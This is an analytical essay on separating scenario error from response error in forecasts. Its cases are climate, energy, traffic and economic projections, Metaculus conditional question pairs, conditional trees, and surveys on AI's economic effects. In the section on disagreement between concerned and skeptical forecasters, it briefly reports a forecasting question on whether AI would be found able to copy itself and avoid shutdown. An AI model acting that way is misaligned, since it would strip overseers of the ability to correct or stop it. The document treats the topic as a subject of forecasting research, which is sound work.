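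They compared each projection with observations in two ways. One was simply warming over time. For the other they divided the warming by the increase in forcing, using the model's own forcing for the model and the estimated real forcing for the world, and multiplied by 3.7, the forcing that comes from doubling carbon dioxide:

implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature) / (change in forcing).

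Suppose a model projected 0.6°C of warming from a forcing increase of 1.2 watts per square meter, and the world then warmed by 0.4°C from an increase of 0.8. The projection was 50 percent too warm, but the implied response is the same in both cases, 0.5°C per watt per square meter, or 1.85°C per doubling of CO2. The error therefore came entirely from the forcing scenario.

Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with the observed warming over time, and 14 with the observed warming per unit of forcing. Five passed only the second test and one passed only the first. The second test is easier to pass in one respect, because uncertainty about past forcing widens the margins. But the five projections that passed only that test also had higher skill scores on it than on the first. A skill score is 1 for perfect agreement with the observations and below 0 for a projection worse than assuming no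 warming. The average skill score was 0.69 on both tests, since other projections lost about as much as these five gained. The table gives some of the largest changes.

| Projection | Its forcing compared with reality | Skill on warming over time | Skill on warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen 1988, Scenario A | Rose 97% faster | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen 1988, Scenario B | Rose 27% faster | 0.48 | 0.79 |
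| Hansen 1988, Scenario C | Roughly constant after 2000 | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| IPCC 1990 | Rose 55% faster | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Mitchell 1970 | At the low end, carbon dioxide only | 0.91 | 0.41 |

James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, called Scenario B perhaps the most plausible of his three. Critics have often cited his projections, which featured prominently in testimony to Congress, as too warm. Scenario B overstated later warming by about 54 percent, but its forcing also rose 27 percent too fast, mainly because Hansen expected more methane and halocarbons (a family of industrial gases that includes refrigerants). Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so his model produced about 21 percent too much warming per unit of forcing, which is within the uncertainty. On this rough calculation, 33 of the 54 points are scenario error and 21 are response error.

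J. M. Mitchell's 1970 projection had the second-best score on warming over time but failed the test of warming relative to forcing. Like several modelers of the 1970s, Mitchell assumed that the atmosphere adjusts to forcing immediately and left out the heat that the oceans absorb, which probably made his model too sensitive. He also counted only carbon dioxide, which made his forcing too low, and the two errors nearly cancelled.

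Hansen's Scenario C failed for a different reason. Its forcing levels off in 2000, but the planet keeps warming for years afterwards because the oceans warm slowly, so warming divided by forcing comes out too high. This ratio is a fair test only when the assumed forcing rises at roughly the real rate. Otherwise someone has to rerun the model with the real forcing.

The real forcing is an estimate. Hausfather and colleagues combined 1,000 versions of it with five temperature records to get 5,000 versions of the observed response, and they reported each skill score with a range. Scenario B's score of 0.79 had a range of 0.41 to 0.98. Scores that rely on estimates of effective compute should also be reported with ranges.

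### Energy projections

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) has published projections in its *Annual Energy Outlook* since 1982. Its analysts put economic growth and the world oil price into a computer model, which calculates energy production, consumption and prices. The main projection, the reference case, also assumes that current laws will not change. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) explains that past editions underestimated wind and solar power partly because they assumed that tax credits would expire, but the government repeatedly extended them. It lists many such causes but does not calculate how much of each error they account for.

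O'Neill and Desai (2003), in *The Accuracy of Past Projections of U.S. Energy Consumption*, found that projections made 10 to 13 years ahead missed total energy consumption by only about 4 percent on average. Consumption equals GDP multiplied by energy intensity, the energy used per dollar of GDP. Over ten years or more, the projections overestimated GDP and underestimated intensity, each by more than 15 percent. If both errors were exactly 15 percent, projected consumption would be 1.15 × 0.85 = 0.98 of the true figure, a miss of 2 percent. Correcting only GDP would increase the miss to 15 percent.

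GDP is mostly an input to the model, so its error is scenario error. O'Neill and Desai regard the error in intensity as a shortcoming of the energy projection itself. The division is approximate because the model's energy intensity depends partly on GDP, and they could not rerun the model with actual GDP. Winebrake and Sakva (2006), in *An Evaluation of errors in US energy forecasts*, found similar cancellation among the errors for homes, commerce, industry and transportation, which were each much larger than the error in the total.

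A response error that is always in the same direction is easier to fix. *Understanding Errors in EIA Projections of Energy Demand* (Fischer, Herrnstadt and Morgenstern, 2008) examined 22 years of projections. After allowing for EIA's errors on GDP, oil prices and the weather, it found that EIA had still underestimated total energy demand by an average of 2 percent a year over horizons of one to five years. Errors for particular fuels and sectors were as high as 7 percent a year.

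The main source of error can also change with time. *Oil Price Forecasting in the 1980s* (Huntington, 1994) reviewed oil price forecasts from 1980, when most analysts expected prices to keep rising. Through 1986, most of the error came from wrong assumptions about economic growth and about supply from outside OPEC. After that, it came mainly from how the models represented consumers' adjustment to prices. People take years to replace cars and furnaces, so a mistake about how they adjust can stay hidden for years. The same could happen with forecasts of how firms respond to better AI.

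### Running an old model again

The cleanest way to measure response error is to put the realized inputs into the original model. Lady (2010), in *Evaluating long term forecasts*, explains that EIA's projections rarely get this test because it requires preserving software and hardware for years or decades, which generally doesn't happen. Lady proposes instead running the model many times under different assumptions while it is current, then fitting a simple equation to the results. Once the realized inputs are known, they can be put into the equation instead of the model.

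EIA's working paper *NEMS Forecast Evaluation Methodology* (2006) tries a version of this on forecasts of American crude oil production in 2005. Its equation has two inputs, the world oil price and the previous year's production. The table shows the percentage by which each forecast exceeded actual production.

| Edition | Published forecast | Equation, original inputs | Equation, actual oil price | Equation, actual 2004 production | Equation, both actual |
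|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 13.7 | 13.8 | 15.0 | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| 1999 | 13.6 | 13.7 | 13.9 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| 2000 | 4.7 | 5.4 | 11.2 | 5.6 | 11.4 |

Using the actual oil price made all three forecasts worse. Oil cost more than twice what EIA had projected, and the equations predict more production when the price is higher. But producers had just had two decades of mostly lower prices, which may have discouraged them from developing new fields, and the equations don't account for that. Hurricane Katrina also cut the year's output by about 5.9 percent. In the 2000 edition, the price forecast was much too low, which had hidden an overestimate of supply.

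Knowing the previous year's production greatly improved the forecasts in the 1998 and 1999 editions, but this is weak evidence that EIA's model is good. Oil production usually changes slowly, so the 2004 figure alone is a close estimate for 2005. Treating the previous year's production as an input attributes some of the response model's errors to the scenario. Correcting an AI forecast with last year's benchmark score would have the same flaw.

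A model that fitted the past almost perfectly can also forecast poorly when given realized inputs. *Backcasting U.S. Oil Demand over a Turbulent Decade* (Huntington, 2011) estimated about 20 equations for oil demand from data up to 1999 and tested them on 2000–2009, supplying actual prices and GDP to the equations that used them. A standard equation with prices and GDP explained more than 99 percent of the variation in the earlier data but missed demand in 2000–2009 by an average of about 8 percent. An equation that only extended past consumption missed by about 3 percent.

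The best equation missed by about 1 percent. It allowed people to respond more strongly when oil reached a record price than when it returned to an earlier level. Huntington compared the equations after the decade was over, so the best one may have led partly by luck, and he warns that a different one may do best for other countries and periods. Still, the comparison gives a useful minimum standard. If a response model with the right inputs can't beat a simple trend, its account of the drivers has not improved the forecast.

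### Road traffic

Before building a road, planners forecast how many vehicles will use it, based on assumptions about population, jobs, fuel prices and travel speeds. *Traffic Forecasting Accuracy Assessment Research* (National Academies, 2020; US National Cooperative Highway Research Program Report 934) compares forecasts with traffic counts for about 1,300 opened projects. Traffic was about 6 percent below forecast on average, and the average error in either direction was 17 percent.

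The economy explains some of this. Each additional percentage point of unemployment in the opening year lowered median traffic by 3 percent relative to the forecast. If two roads have the same forecast, the one that opens with unemployment at 9.5 percent should get about 15 percent less traffic than the one that opens with unemployment at 4.5 percent. Forecasters seem to have assumed that the economy would not change after they made their forecasts.

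The research team then studied six projects in detail. For five of them, it replaced the planners' assumptions with realized values, either by rerunning the traffic model or by applying estimates of how strongly traffic responds to each input. Negative numbers in the table mean fewer vehicles came than forecast.

| Project | Miss with the original inputs | Miss with realized inputs |
|---|---|---|
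| Eastown Road Extension, Ohio | −43% | −28% |
| Indian Street Bridge, Florida | −60% | −56% |
| Central Artery Tunnel, Boston | −16% | −10% |
| Cynthiana Bypass, Kentucky | −27% | −8% |
| US-41, Wisconsin | −5% | −6% |

The average error fell from about 30 percent to 22 percent, so most of it remained. The text of the National Academies report says that corrected inputs removed most of the error in four of the five cases, but in the table this is true only of the Cynthiana Bypass. The text and table also give different figures for Eastown Road. The biggest correction at Cynthiana was to the forecast of traffic entering from outside the area. Like the previous year's oil production, that input is very close to the outcome itself.

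For the Indian Street Bridge, the team corrected the inputs for jobs, population and fuel prices and still could not explain why traffic was less than half the forecast. On US-41, correcting population reduced the error to 4 percent, but also correcting the fuel price raised it to 6 percent. Drivers there have no practical alternative to the car, so fuel prices affected them less than the calculation implied.

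The sixth project, the South Bay Expressway in San Diego, was a private toll road that opened in November 2007, just before the recession. When traffic fell short, the operator raised the tolls, which drove away more traffic, and it went bankrupt in 2010. The toll was an input to the forecast but also a response to low traffic, so an analyst who put in the realized toll would blame the scenario for a loss that began with weak demand. The team could not calculate from the surviving documents how much each cause contributed.

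### Economic forecasts

Economists distinguish between ex ante and ex post forecasts. An ex ante forecast uses only what the forecaster knew at the time, including guesses about exogenous variables, which the model takes as given, such as government spending. An ex post forecast uses the same model with the realized values of those variables. The error in the ex post forecast is the response error, and the difference between the two forecasts is the scenario error. Haitovsky, Treyz and Su (1974), in *Sample Period Simulations and Mechanical Ex Post Forecasts*, used this method on models of the American economy to isolate the models' own error.

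Their ex post forecasts were "mechanical", meaning that no forecaster adjusted the results. Published economic forecasts often include such adjustments. A forecaster who knows that her model tends to overstate consumer spending may lower its estimate before publishing. Her ex ante forecast can then beat a mechanical ex post one, even though some of its inputs were wrong, because the ex post one omits her correction. A fair comparison would keep the correction and change only the inputs.

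Ex post scores can also mislead when models take different variables as given. If one model calculates net exports while another receives them as an input, the second has an advantage in predicting GDP, because net exports are part of GDP. Likewise, an AI forecaster whose response model conditions on compute alone faces a harder task than one whose model also conditions on algorithmic progress.

Central banks routinely publish conditional forecasts, because inflation depends partly on the interest rates they will set. A bank can assume that its rate will stay where it is, follow the path financial markets expect, or follow the bank's own plans. The Bank of England has published inflation forecasts on each of the first two assumptions, and Norway's central bank publishes the interest rate path it expects to follow.

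Suppose a central bank forecasts 3.0 percent inflation if its rate stays at 4 percent, and its model implies that raising the rate by one point would lower inflation by 0.3 points. The bank raises the rate to 5 percent, and inflation is 3.1 percent. The model would have forecast 2.7 percent at that rate, so the response error is +0.4 points and the scenario error is −0.3 points. Because these errors mostly cancel, the original forecast missed by only 0.1 points.

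Interest rates and inflation can share a cause, just as compute and AI capabilities can. If a jump in energy prices raised both, the +0.4 reflects that shock rather than a mistake about interest rates. To check this, the bank would have to enter the realized energy price in the model as well as the realized interest rate.

### What the split requires

All of these comparisons need a driver that somebody measures independently of the forecaster. Even when the driver is an official statistic, the forecasts may need converting. O'Neill and Desai had to convert every edition's GDP projections into 1996 dollars, and editions before 1993 had projected gross national product, a slightly different quantity. Old forecasts of "compute" will need similar conversion if people later settle on one definition.

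The response model must also be preserved in a usable form. The Ohio transportation department still had the model runs for Eastown Road, and repeating the forecast in a newer version of the software changed the traffic volumes by less than 2 percent. Hausfather and colleagues did not have to run any old climate models, because the original papers had published their forcings, and warming is roughly proportional to forcing. The traffic researchers said their biggest challenge was obtaining the data. Several agencies have since begun to archive their forecasts, including thousands for roads that had not yet opened.

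Finally, the analyst needs many resolved cases that are as independent as possible. The 1,300 road projects opened in different places and years, so a surprise at one often had no effect on another. EIA's editions overlap, so an oil shock in 1990 would have caused errors in every projection for that year. The 17 climate projections all covered the same planet. AI forecasts have this problem too, since all forecasts of 2028 capabilities will be scored against the same path of compute and the same few leading models.

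## Linked question pairs and conditional trees

Few AI forecasters have a response model that someone could rerun with the realized inputs, but they can still say what they would expect if compute grew quickly and if it did not. Metaculus has tried to collect such answers by linking pairs of its existing questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute has tried by interviewing experts to find the conditions that would change their forecasts most.

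### Conditional pairs on Metaculus

Each pair has a parent question, which supplies the condition, and a child question, which forecasters answer once for each possible answer to the parent. In the example Metaculus (2023) used to launch the format, the parent asked whether Bing would have at least 5 percent of the search engine market in March 2024. The child asked whether the market value of Alphabet, which owns Google, would fall below $1 trillion by 2025. The Metaculus community gave a fall below $1 trillion a 56 percent chance if Bing reached 5 percent and a 44 percent chance if it didn't.

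When the parent resolves, the branch that did not occur becomes void ("annulled" in Metaculus' *FAQ*). The other branch stays open until the child resolves and is then scored normally.

Because both halves of a pair are existing questions, the condition already has resolution criteria. But Metaculus accepts pairs in which a third factor drives both events, so the difference between the branches may not be an effect of the condition. One pair it suggested asks whether TikTok's American business would be sold before 2024 if the United States did not ban the app before then, but a sale could have been the reason there was no ban.

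Metaculus later allowed child questions with numeric or date answers, for which the forecaster enters a probability distribution in each branch. This suits AI forecasting, where many questions ask when something will happen. The parent must still be a yes-or-no question, so a pair conditioned on compute has to use a threshold, and each branch then covers a wide range of compute growth.

From October 2023 to December 2024, Metaculus ran a tournament of only conditional questions. Metaculus' *Conditional Cup* (2023) describes a plan for one new conditional question a week, about 60 in all, with forecasts on both branches. The tournament's page gives neither the number of pairs that resolved nor the accuracy of the forecasts. Only one branch of each pair can be scored, so someone who entered 120 probabilities could receive at most 60 scores, which is a small sample. If a perfectly calibrated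 forecaster gave 70 percent to each of 60 independent events, the share that happened would fall outside 64 to 76 percent about a third of the time.

### Pairs about compute and regulation

The parent question in one Metaculus pair is whether the United States would restrict compute before 2026, and the child question is when AI systems will be capable of developing AI software. The combined estimate of the 12 people who answered was July 13, 2028 with restrictions and April 10, 2027 without them, a difference of 15 months. The United States did not impose restrictions in time, so Metaculus annulled the 2028 forecast and left the 2027 one open.

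In a similar pair on Metaculus, the parent question was whether three AI labs would constrain their capabilities before 2026. Its 15 forecasters expected artificial general intelligence in May 2030 if the labs did and April 2028 if they did not. The labs did not, and Metaculus annulled the 2030 forecast.

A government considering restrictions would want to know whether the forecasts for 2028 and 2030 were accurate, but no outcome can now show this. Forecasters also had little reason to work hard on them, because such an unlikely branch hardly affects anyone's expected score. At one point, the 38 people who answered Metaculus' *Will the US place restrictions on the total compute capacity* (2023) put the chance at 1 percent.

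The surviving branches will produce scores, but the scores will provide little information about response models. A forecast that assumes something 99 percent likely is almost the same as an unconditional forecast. "No restrictions" is compatible with training compute that doubles each year or grows tenfold, so a wrong forecast could still come from either scenario error or response error. Both pairs condition on a decision to limit AI. Separating the two errors would require conditioning on how much compute or money goes into AI.

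A condition on an amount, such as training compute, may never be resolved. Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) asked about a model trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations before 2026. The community gave it a 90 percent probability, but Metaculus annulled the question. Metaculus annuls a question when it is underspecified or when events overturn one of its assumptions. If this question had been the parent in a pair, neither branch's condition would have been confirmed, and forecasts on both branches would have gone unscored.

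In May 2023 Metaculus collected more conditional forecasts about regulation at a workshop with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. About 20 forecasters and subject experts took part, and five or six answered each question. They gave a 90 percent chance that AI agents would improve their own software in a self-reinforcing way if the government did not restrict programs' access to AI models, 67 percent if it did, and 60 percent if it also banned the open release of powerful models.

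The workshop put the probability of access restrictions by 2027 at 7 percent, and of both policies at 5 percent. Access restrictions without a release ban therefore had a probability of 2 percent. For the 67 percent to be the right average, the chance of self-improvement in that case has to be

(0.07 × 0.67 − 0.05 × 0.60) / 0.02 = 0.85.

Access restrictions alone would thus have lowered the chance only from 90 to about 85 percent, although the workshop's summary lists them among the most promising policies. The 85 is rough because these are rounded medians from a handful of people, but nobody could have noticed this mismatch from unconditional forecasts.

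One of the workshop's conditional forecasts can nearly be scored. Participants gave American compute restrictions by 2025 a 30 percent chance if a moderate AI catastrophe came first and a 10 percent chance if it didn't. There were no restrictions, so the Brier score would be 0.09 if a catastrophe occurred and 0.01 if it didn't. Deciding whether one occurred would require judgment, since the definition was a disaster that prompted public concern from a senior official of one of five major powers. Compute is the outcome in this forecast, however, not the condition. No forecaster is known to have received a score on an AI question pair whose parent was compute, chips, investment or regulation.

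### Building a conditional tree

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for good conditions through interviews instead of waiting for users to propose them. They wanted conditions for forecasting whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and its risks and three superforecasters for about an hour each, and offered $1,000 to people whose interviews produced the most valuable questions.

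The interviewee first gave a probability of extinction. Then, for each of three dates in turn, originally 2030, 2050 and 2070, the interviewee thought of events that would signal a higher risk, picked one with at least a 10 percent chance of happening, and gave a new probability of extinction assuming it happened. Each event is a node, and the linked nodes form the tree. The fixed dates did not suit people who expected fast progress, so interviewers began to let them choose their own.

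A team of question writers turned the events into 75 questions with precise rules for resolving them. They adjusted thresholds so that neither answer was close to certain, because we learn little from questions with predictable answers. Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute rating each question, and five people familiar with the experts' views stood in for the experts. The researchers chose 11 questions, a few at random and the rest using these ratings, and later added two more. The superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each of these. Eleven experts also took part, but each saw only some of the questions, so at most six answered any one of them.

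The sample was skewed toward experts with high estimates of extinction risk. Thirteen of the 21 interviewed put the risk above 10 percent, whereas the median expert in an earlier tournament by the institute had said 3 percent. McCaslin and colleagues were testing a method and did not need a representative sample, but the ratings are weak evidence of what AI experts in general believe.

### Value of information

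The researchers ranked questions by value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to one question to improve her forecast on another. Call the ultimate outcome *U* and the possible condition *C*. The formula is

VOI = P(*C*) × *D*(P(*U*|*C*), P(*U*)) + P(not *C*) × *D*(P(*U*|not *C*), P(*U*)),

where *D*(*a*, *b*) = *a* ln(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) ln((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)). If a forecaster comes to believe *a*, then *D*(*a*, *b*) is the improvement she expects in her logarithmic score from changing her forecast from *b* to *a*.

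Ada, from the first section, has all four numbers. She gives fast compute growth 70 percent, the milestone 60 percent if growth is fast and 20 percent if it is slow, and the milestone overall 48 percent. For her, *D*(0.6, 0.48) is 0.029 and *D*(0.2, 0.48) is 0.170, so

VOI = 0.7 × 0.029 + 0.3 × 0.170 = 0.071.

Knowing whether the milestone would happen would improve Ada's expected score by 0.692, the most that any question could be worth to her. Learning how fast compute grows is therefore worth about 10 percent of the maximum to her. Ben also gives the milestone a 48 percent chance, but he thinks compute matters more, so learning how fast it grows is worth 24 percent of the maximum to him. McCaslin and colleagues rank questions by this percentage.

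A question can have low value because its answer would change nothing or because everyone already expects the answer. METR (2025) published forecasts by experts and superforecasters on whether growth in effective compute would accelerate, some conditional on hypothetical results. Both groups said that scores above human level on RE-Bench, a set of day-long AI research tasks, would tell them little, since many expected AI to max out the benchmark by 2027. The experts thought a threefold acceleration would become more likely than not if there were an expert consensus that AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters were much more skeptical.

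Ada's first three numbers, P(*U*), P(*C*) and P(*U*|*C*), determine the fourth, P(*U*|not *C*), since (0.48 − 0.7 × 0.6) / 0.3 = 0.2. A survey that asks for all four can therefore receive contradictory answers. McCaslin and colleagues asked for three and checked that P(*U*) was larger than P(*C*) × P(*U*|*C*). For example, someone who gives a condition a 50 percent chance, and extinction a 10 percent chance if the condition is met, cannot put extinction below 5 percent overall. The survey prompted people who broke this rule to revise their answers, and the researchers contacted those who still broke it at the end.

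*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, an essay on joint work with Rajashree Agrawal, instead keeps inconsistent answers. In its example, an expert starts at 10 percent, thinks about a related event, and finds that the branches average 13 percent. The essay takes this change as a sign that the event was worth thinking about. But the change itself then raises the score under the formula. Moving from 10 to 13 percent adds 1.4 percent of the maximum even if the event has no bearing on the outcome, enough to have put an irrelevant question among the superforecasters' top five.

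Keeping inconsistent answers may help an interviewer understand an expert, but it complicates scoring. If an unconditional forecast isn't the weighted average of its branches, it contains an error that comes from neither the forecast of the scenario nor the forecast of the response to it. Crowds produce such inconsistencies too. On one Metaculus pair, 52 forecasters gave American compute restrictions before 2050 a 30 percent chance if AI matches human intelligence by 2040 and 15 percent if it doesn't. A separate question on the same restrictions, with 106 forecasters, was at 39.9 percent, higher than either branch, possibly just because different people answered at different times.

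### What the rankings showed

The 2030 question that superforecasters rated most informative was about AI systems that shut many people out of voting, banking, housing or the internet. It scored 3.55 percent of the maximum, but most of that came from one forecaster, who gave the event a 0.5 percent chance and said it would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1 to 10 percent. Under the formula, those numbers give a score of 25 percent of the maximum. The other seven forecasters averaged about 0.5 percent. None of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant.

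McCaslin and colleagues also had the superforecasters rate ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold, a prediction market site. Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = 0.025). Among later questions they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not significant. The comparison somewhat favored the interview questions, because the same eight superforecasters had helped to pick them by rating them in the first round, while the platform questions were chosen for their popularity. The result is therefore good evidence that popularity is a poor guide to informativeness, but weaker evidence that the interviews caused the improvement.

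Some of the rated questions concern upstream drivers. For each of these, the table gives group averages for the chance that it resolves yes, the factor by which a yes would multiply a forecaster's probability of extinction, and the value of information as a share of the maximum.

| Question | Group | Chance of yes | Factor if yes | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years before 2030 | Superforecasters | 33% | 2.5 | 1.68% |
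| | Experts | 17% | 1.2 | 0.64% |
| High government or private AI spending with no dominant country or company, by 2030 | Superforecasters | 39% | 1.0 | 0.26% |
| | Experts | 38% | 1.1 | 0.37% |
| High compute spending, difficult alignment and little political attention to safety, by 2070 | Superforecasters | 38% | 1.3 | 0.54% |
| | Experts | 19% | 4.2 | 10.19% |

The revenue question is the closest to a pure driver. Doubling every two years means that deep learning revenue grows about 41 percent a year. The superforecasters ranked the question second among the 2030 questions and the experts ranked it fourth. The experts were far more worried about AI, but they thought such growth half as likely as the superforecasters did. The question's high rank among the superforecasters probably reflects a few large answers, because it came out about average after McCaslin and colleagues adjusted for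 each person's tendency to give high or low ratings.

In 2030, the revenue question can be used to score a forecast of a driver. The factor of 2.5 is a response model, and its outcome won't be known until 2100. Even if someone could check the factor, it would not measure the effect of extra revenue on the risk, because rapid revenue growth would also be a sign that AI had become more capable. The question on compute spending in 2070 mixes the driver with politics and the difficulty of alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), so a yes could have raised the experts' fears for reasons unrelated to compute. A popular Metaculus question on compute restrictions scored 0.13 percent among the superforecasters.

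Seven superforecasters then built a full tree from the four questions they had found most informative. Each person gave a probability for each of the 16 combinations of yes-or-no answers, and a forecast of extinction given that combination. A spreadsheet showed the overall forecast these implied. The average overall forecast was 0.94 percent. It fell to about 0.3 times that if none of the four events happened and rose to 10.7 times that if all of them did. Splitting a score requires a complete set of probabilities and forecasts like this one.

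Those forecasts were also unstable. The average was 0.25 percent in the main survey in July 2023 and had nearly quadrupled by the following spring, although none of the four questions had resolved. That was a larger change than the group had expected from almost any single event. Most of the rise came from two people, one of whom went from 0.1 to 0.4 percent and the other from 1 to 4.2 percent.

The conditional forecasts are also hard to interpret. A reader asked the Forecasting Research Institute why experts thought extinction was nearly twice as likely if AI had shut many people out of society, since such an event might instead spur governments to act. The institute replied that only four to six experts had rated each question. It added that concerned participants in another of its projects would have worried less about extinction after AI incidents that killed large numbers of people,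 because they expected society to react.

### Where the concerned and the skeptical disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute used conditional questions to find out why two groups disagreed about AI risk (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). Eleven participants, all experts, were worried about an existential catastrophe from AI before 2100. The other eleven, nine of them superforecasters, were skeptical. Over eight weeks in 2023 they read, debated and made forecasts. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics' median forecast of the probability of such a catastrophe rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent.

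Participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and substantially change their forecasts. To compare cruxes, the institute calculated how much each person's forecast would change after a yes and after a no, weighted the two changes by the probability of each answer, and worked out how much closer the groups' forecasts would be on average. One of the best cruxes asked whether METR or a similar organization would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The skeptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would shift their views. The concerned group said it would worry less if years of progress passed without such a finding.

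Even so, a top crux was expected to close only about 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points that separated the median pair, or 5 percent. The near-term economic effects of AI and progress in many capabilities, which people often argue about, were weak cruxes. Questions about alignment mattered most to the concerned group, while questions about lethal technologies and power-seeking AI mattered more to the skeptics.

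The groups barely disagreed about whether powerful AI would arrive. The median skeptic gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent. Assuming any catastrophe would come through such systems, dividing each group's risk by its probability of powerful AI gives a rough conditional forecast of 0.13 percent for the skeptics and 23 percent for the concerned. Almost the whole gap therefore comes from what each group expects to happen if powerful AI arrives, including how quickly it would gain power. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

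This use of conditional forecasts does not require knowing the outcome. It shows what people disagree about but not who is right, which suits both of the institute's projects because they aimed to find informative questions, not to grade forecasters. The institute has also put the extinction question, four of its indicators and the matching pairs on Metaculus. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lists July 1, 2100 as the end date of the series.

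Most of the cruxes resolve in 2030, when the institute can grade the short-term forecasts and see whether participants change their minds as much as they said they would. Tetlock's political experts changed their beliefs by only 19 to 59 percent of the amount their earlier answers implied. If the participants do the same, a crux that should close 5 percent of the gap will close 1 to 3 percent.

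## Surveys that ask for outcomes under several AI scenarios

The Metaculus pairs and the conditional trees divide the future with yes-or-no questions. Other researchers describe a few scenarios, ask people how likely each one is, and then ask them to forecast the same outcomes under each. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues did this for the American economy in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, they collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy (the "AI experts"), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the economists and AI experts earned $100 an hour.

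These surveys condition on AI capability, which comes later in the causal chain than compute. Each scenario describes what AI systems can do at the end of 2030, regardless of how much compute and money that took. Capability is the driver of the economic outcomes being forecast, so a wrong guess about how capable AI becomes counts as a scenario error.

### Three versions of 2030

In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. It rarely solves hard research problems, and its robots can load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days, and robots can load the dishwasher in any American home as fast as people do. In the rapid scenario, no freelance software engineer can outperform it, research that used to take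 years takes days or months, and robots can also fix plumbing. A capability counts only if the AI costs no more than a human professional and is about as reliable. It does not have to be in wide use, since regulation or habit could delay adoption.

On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6 percent, the moderate one 47.4 percent and the rapid one 14.0 percent. Superforecasters expected slightly slower progress, giving the slow scenario 45.0 percent and the rapid one 12.6 percent. The table gives the economists' median forecasts. Labor force participation is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6 percent in January 2025.

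| Outcome | Unconditional | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth a year, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| GDP growth a year, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Labor force participation, 2030 | 61.0% | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% |
| Labor force participation, 2050 | 58.3% | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% |
| Workers' share of business output, 2050 | 50% | 52% | 50% | 45% |
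| AI's share of US electricity use, 2030 | 4.0% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 7.4% |

Even if AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, the economists expect growth rates that the United States has seen before. The AI experts expect faster growth, 5.3 percent a year in the late 2040s under rapid progress, but far below the 30 percent that some writers on explosive growth have discussed.

It may seem odd that economists put 61 percent on moderate or rapid progress and still forecast ordinary growth. Their conditional forecasts explain it. Weighting the three medians for 2025–2029 by the average probabilities gives

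0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.47,

almost exactly the unconditional 2.5. Doubling the chance of rapid progress to 28 percent, at the expense of the other two scenarios, would add only about 0.14 points. The economists' reasons for expecting small effects include slow adoption, an aging population and a scarcity of energy, chips and data centers. The last reason concerns upstream drivers. A scenario about capabilities leaves open whether there are enough chips to run the capable systems in every firm that wants them.

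Karger and colleagues used the forecasts of labor force participation to estimate roughly how many jobs AI would eliminate. The participation rate was 62 percent in February 2026, and the forecasts have it falling 7 points by 2050 under rapid progress and 2.8 points under slow progress. The 4.2-point difference, applied to 270 million people, is about 11 million, which they round to 10 million. They warn that this isn't a clean estimate of AI's effect, because worlds with rapid and slow progress would differ in other ways. The estimate also depends on how they weighted respondents. The economists who responded were younger and more European than those invited, and correcting for this lowered the 2050 rapid-progress forecast from 58 to 55 percent.

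### Splitting the disagreement

Two economists who disagree about growth in 2050 may disagree about how capable AI will be, or about what capable AI would do. Karger and colleagues separate these sources of disagreement by splitting a variance, the average squared distance from the mean. They illustrate the method with two invented forecasters and two scenarios, one of which combines slow and moderate progress.

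| Forecaster | Scenario | Probability | Mean GDP growth | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rapid | 40% | 8.0% | 0.9 |
| A | Slow or moderate | 60% | 2.0% | 0.6 |
| B | Rapid | 10% | 6.0% | 0.9 |
| B | Slow or moderate | 90% | 2.4% | 0.6 |

The method draws a forecaster at random, then a scenario using that forecaster's probabilities, then a growth rate from that forecaster's range for the scenario. The rapid scenario comes up 25 percent of the time. Forecaster A accounts for 80 percent of those draws, because A gives the scenario four times the probability that the other forecaster does, so the average growth rate is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6 percent. In the other scenario, A's weight is 40 percent and the average is 2.24 percent. The gap between the scenarios is therefore 5.36 percentage points.

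The total variance of the growth rate has four parts:

| Source of variance | Calculation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6² | 0.47 | 8% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 0.25 × (0.8 × 0.2 × 2²) + 0.75 × (0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4²) | 0.19 | 3% |
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will occur | ½ × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9) × 5.36² | 4.74 | 78% |
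| Disagreement about the scenarios' probabilities | 0.15² × 5.36² | 0.65 | 11% |

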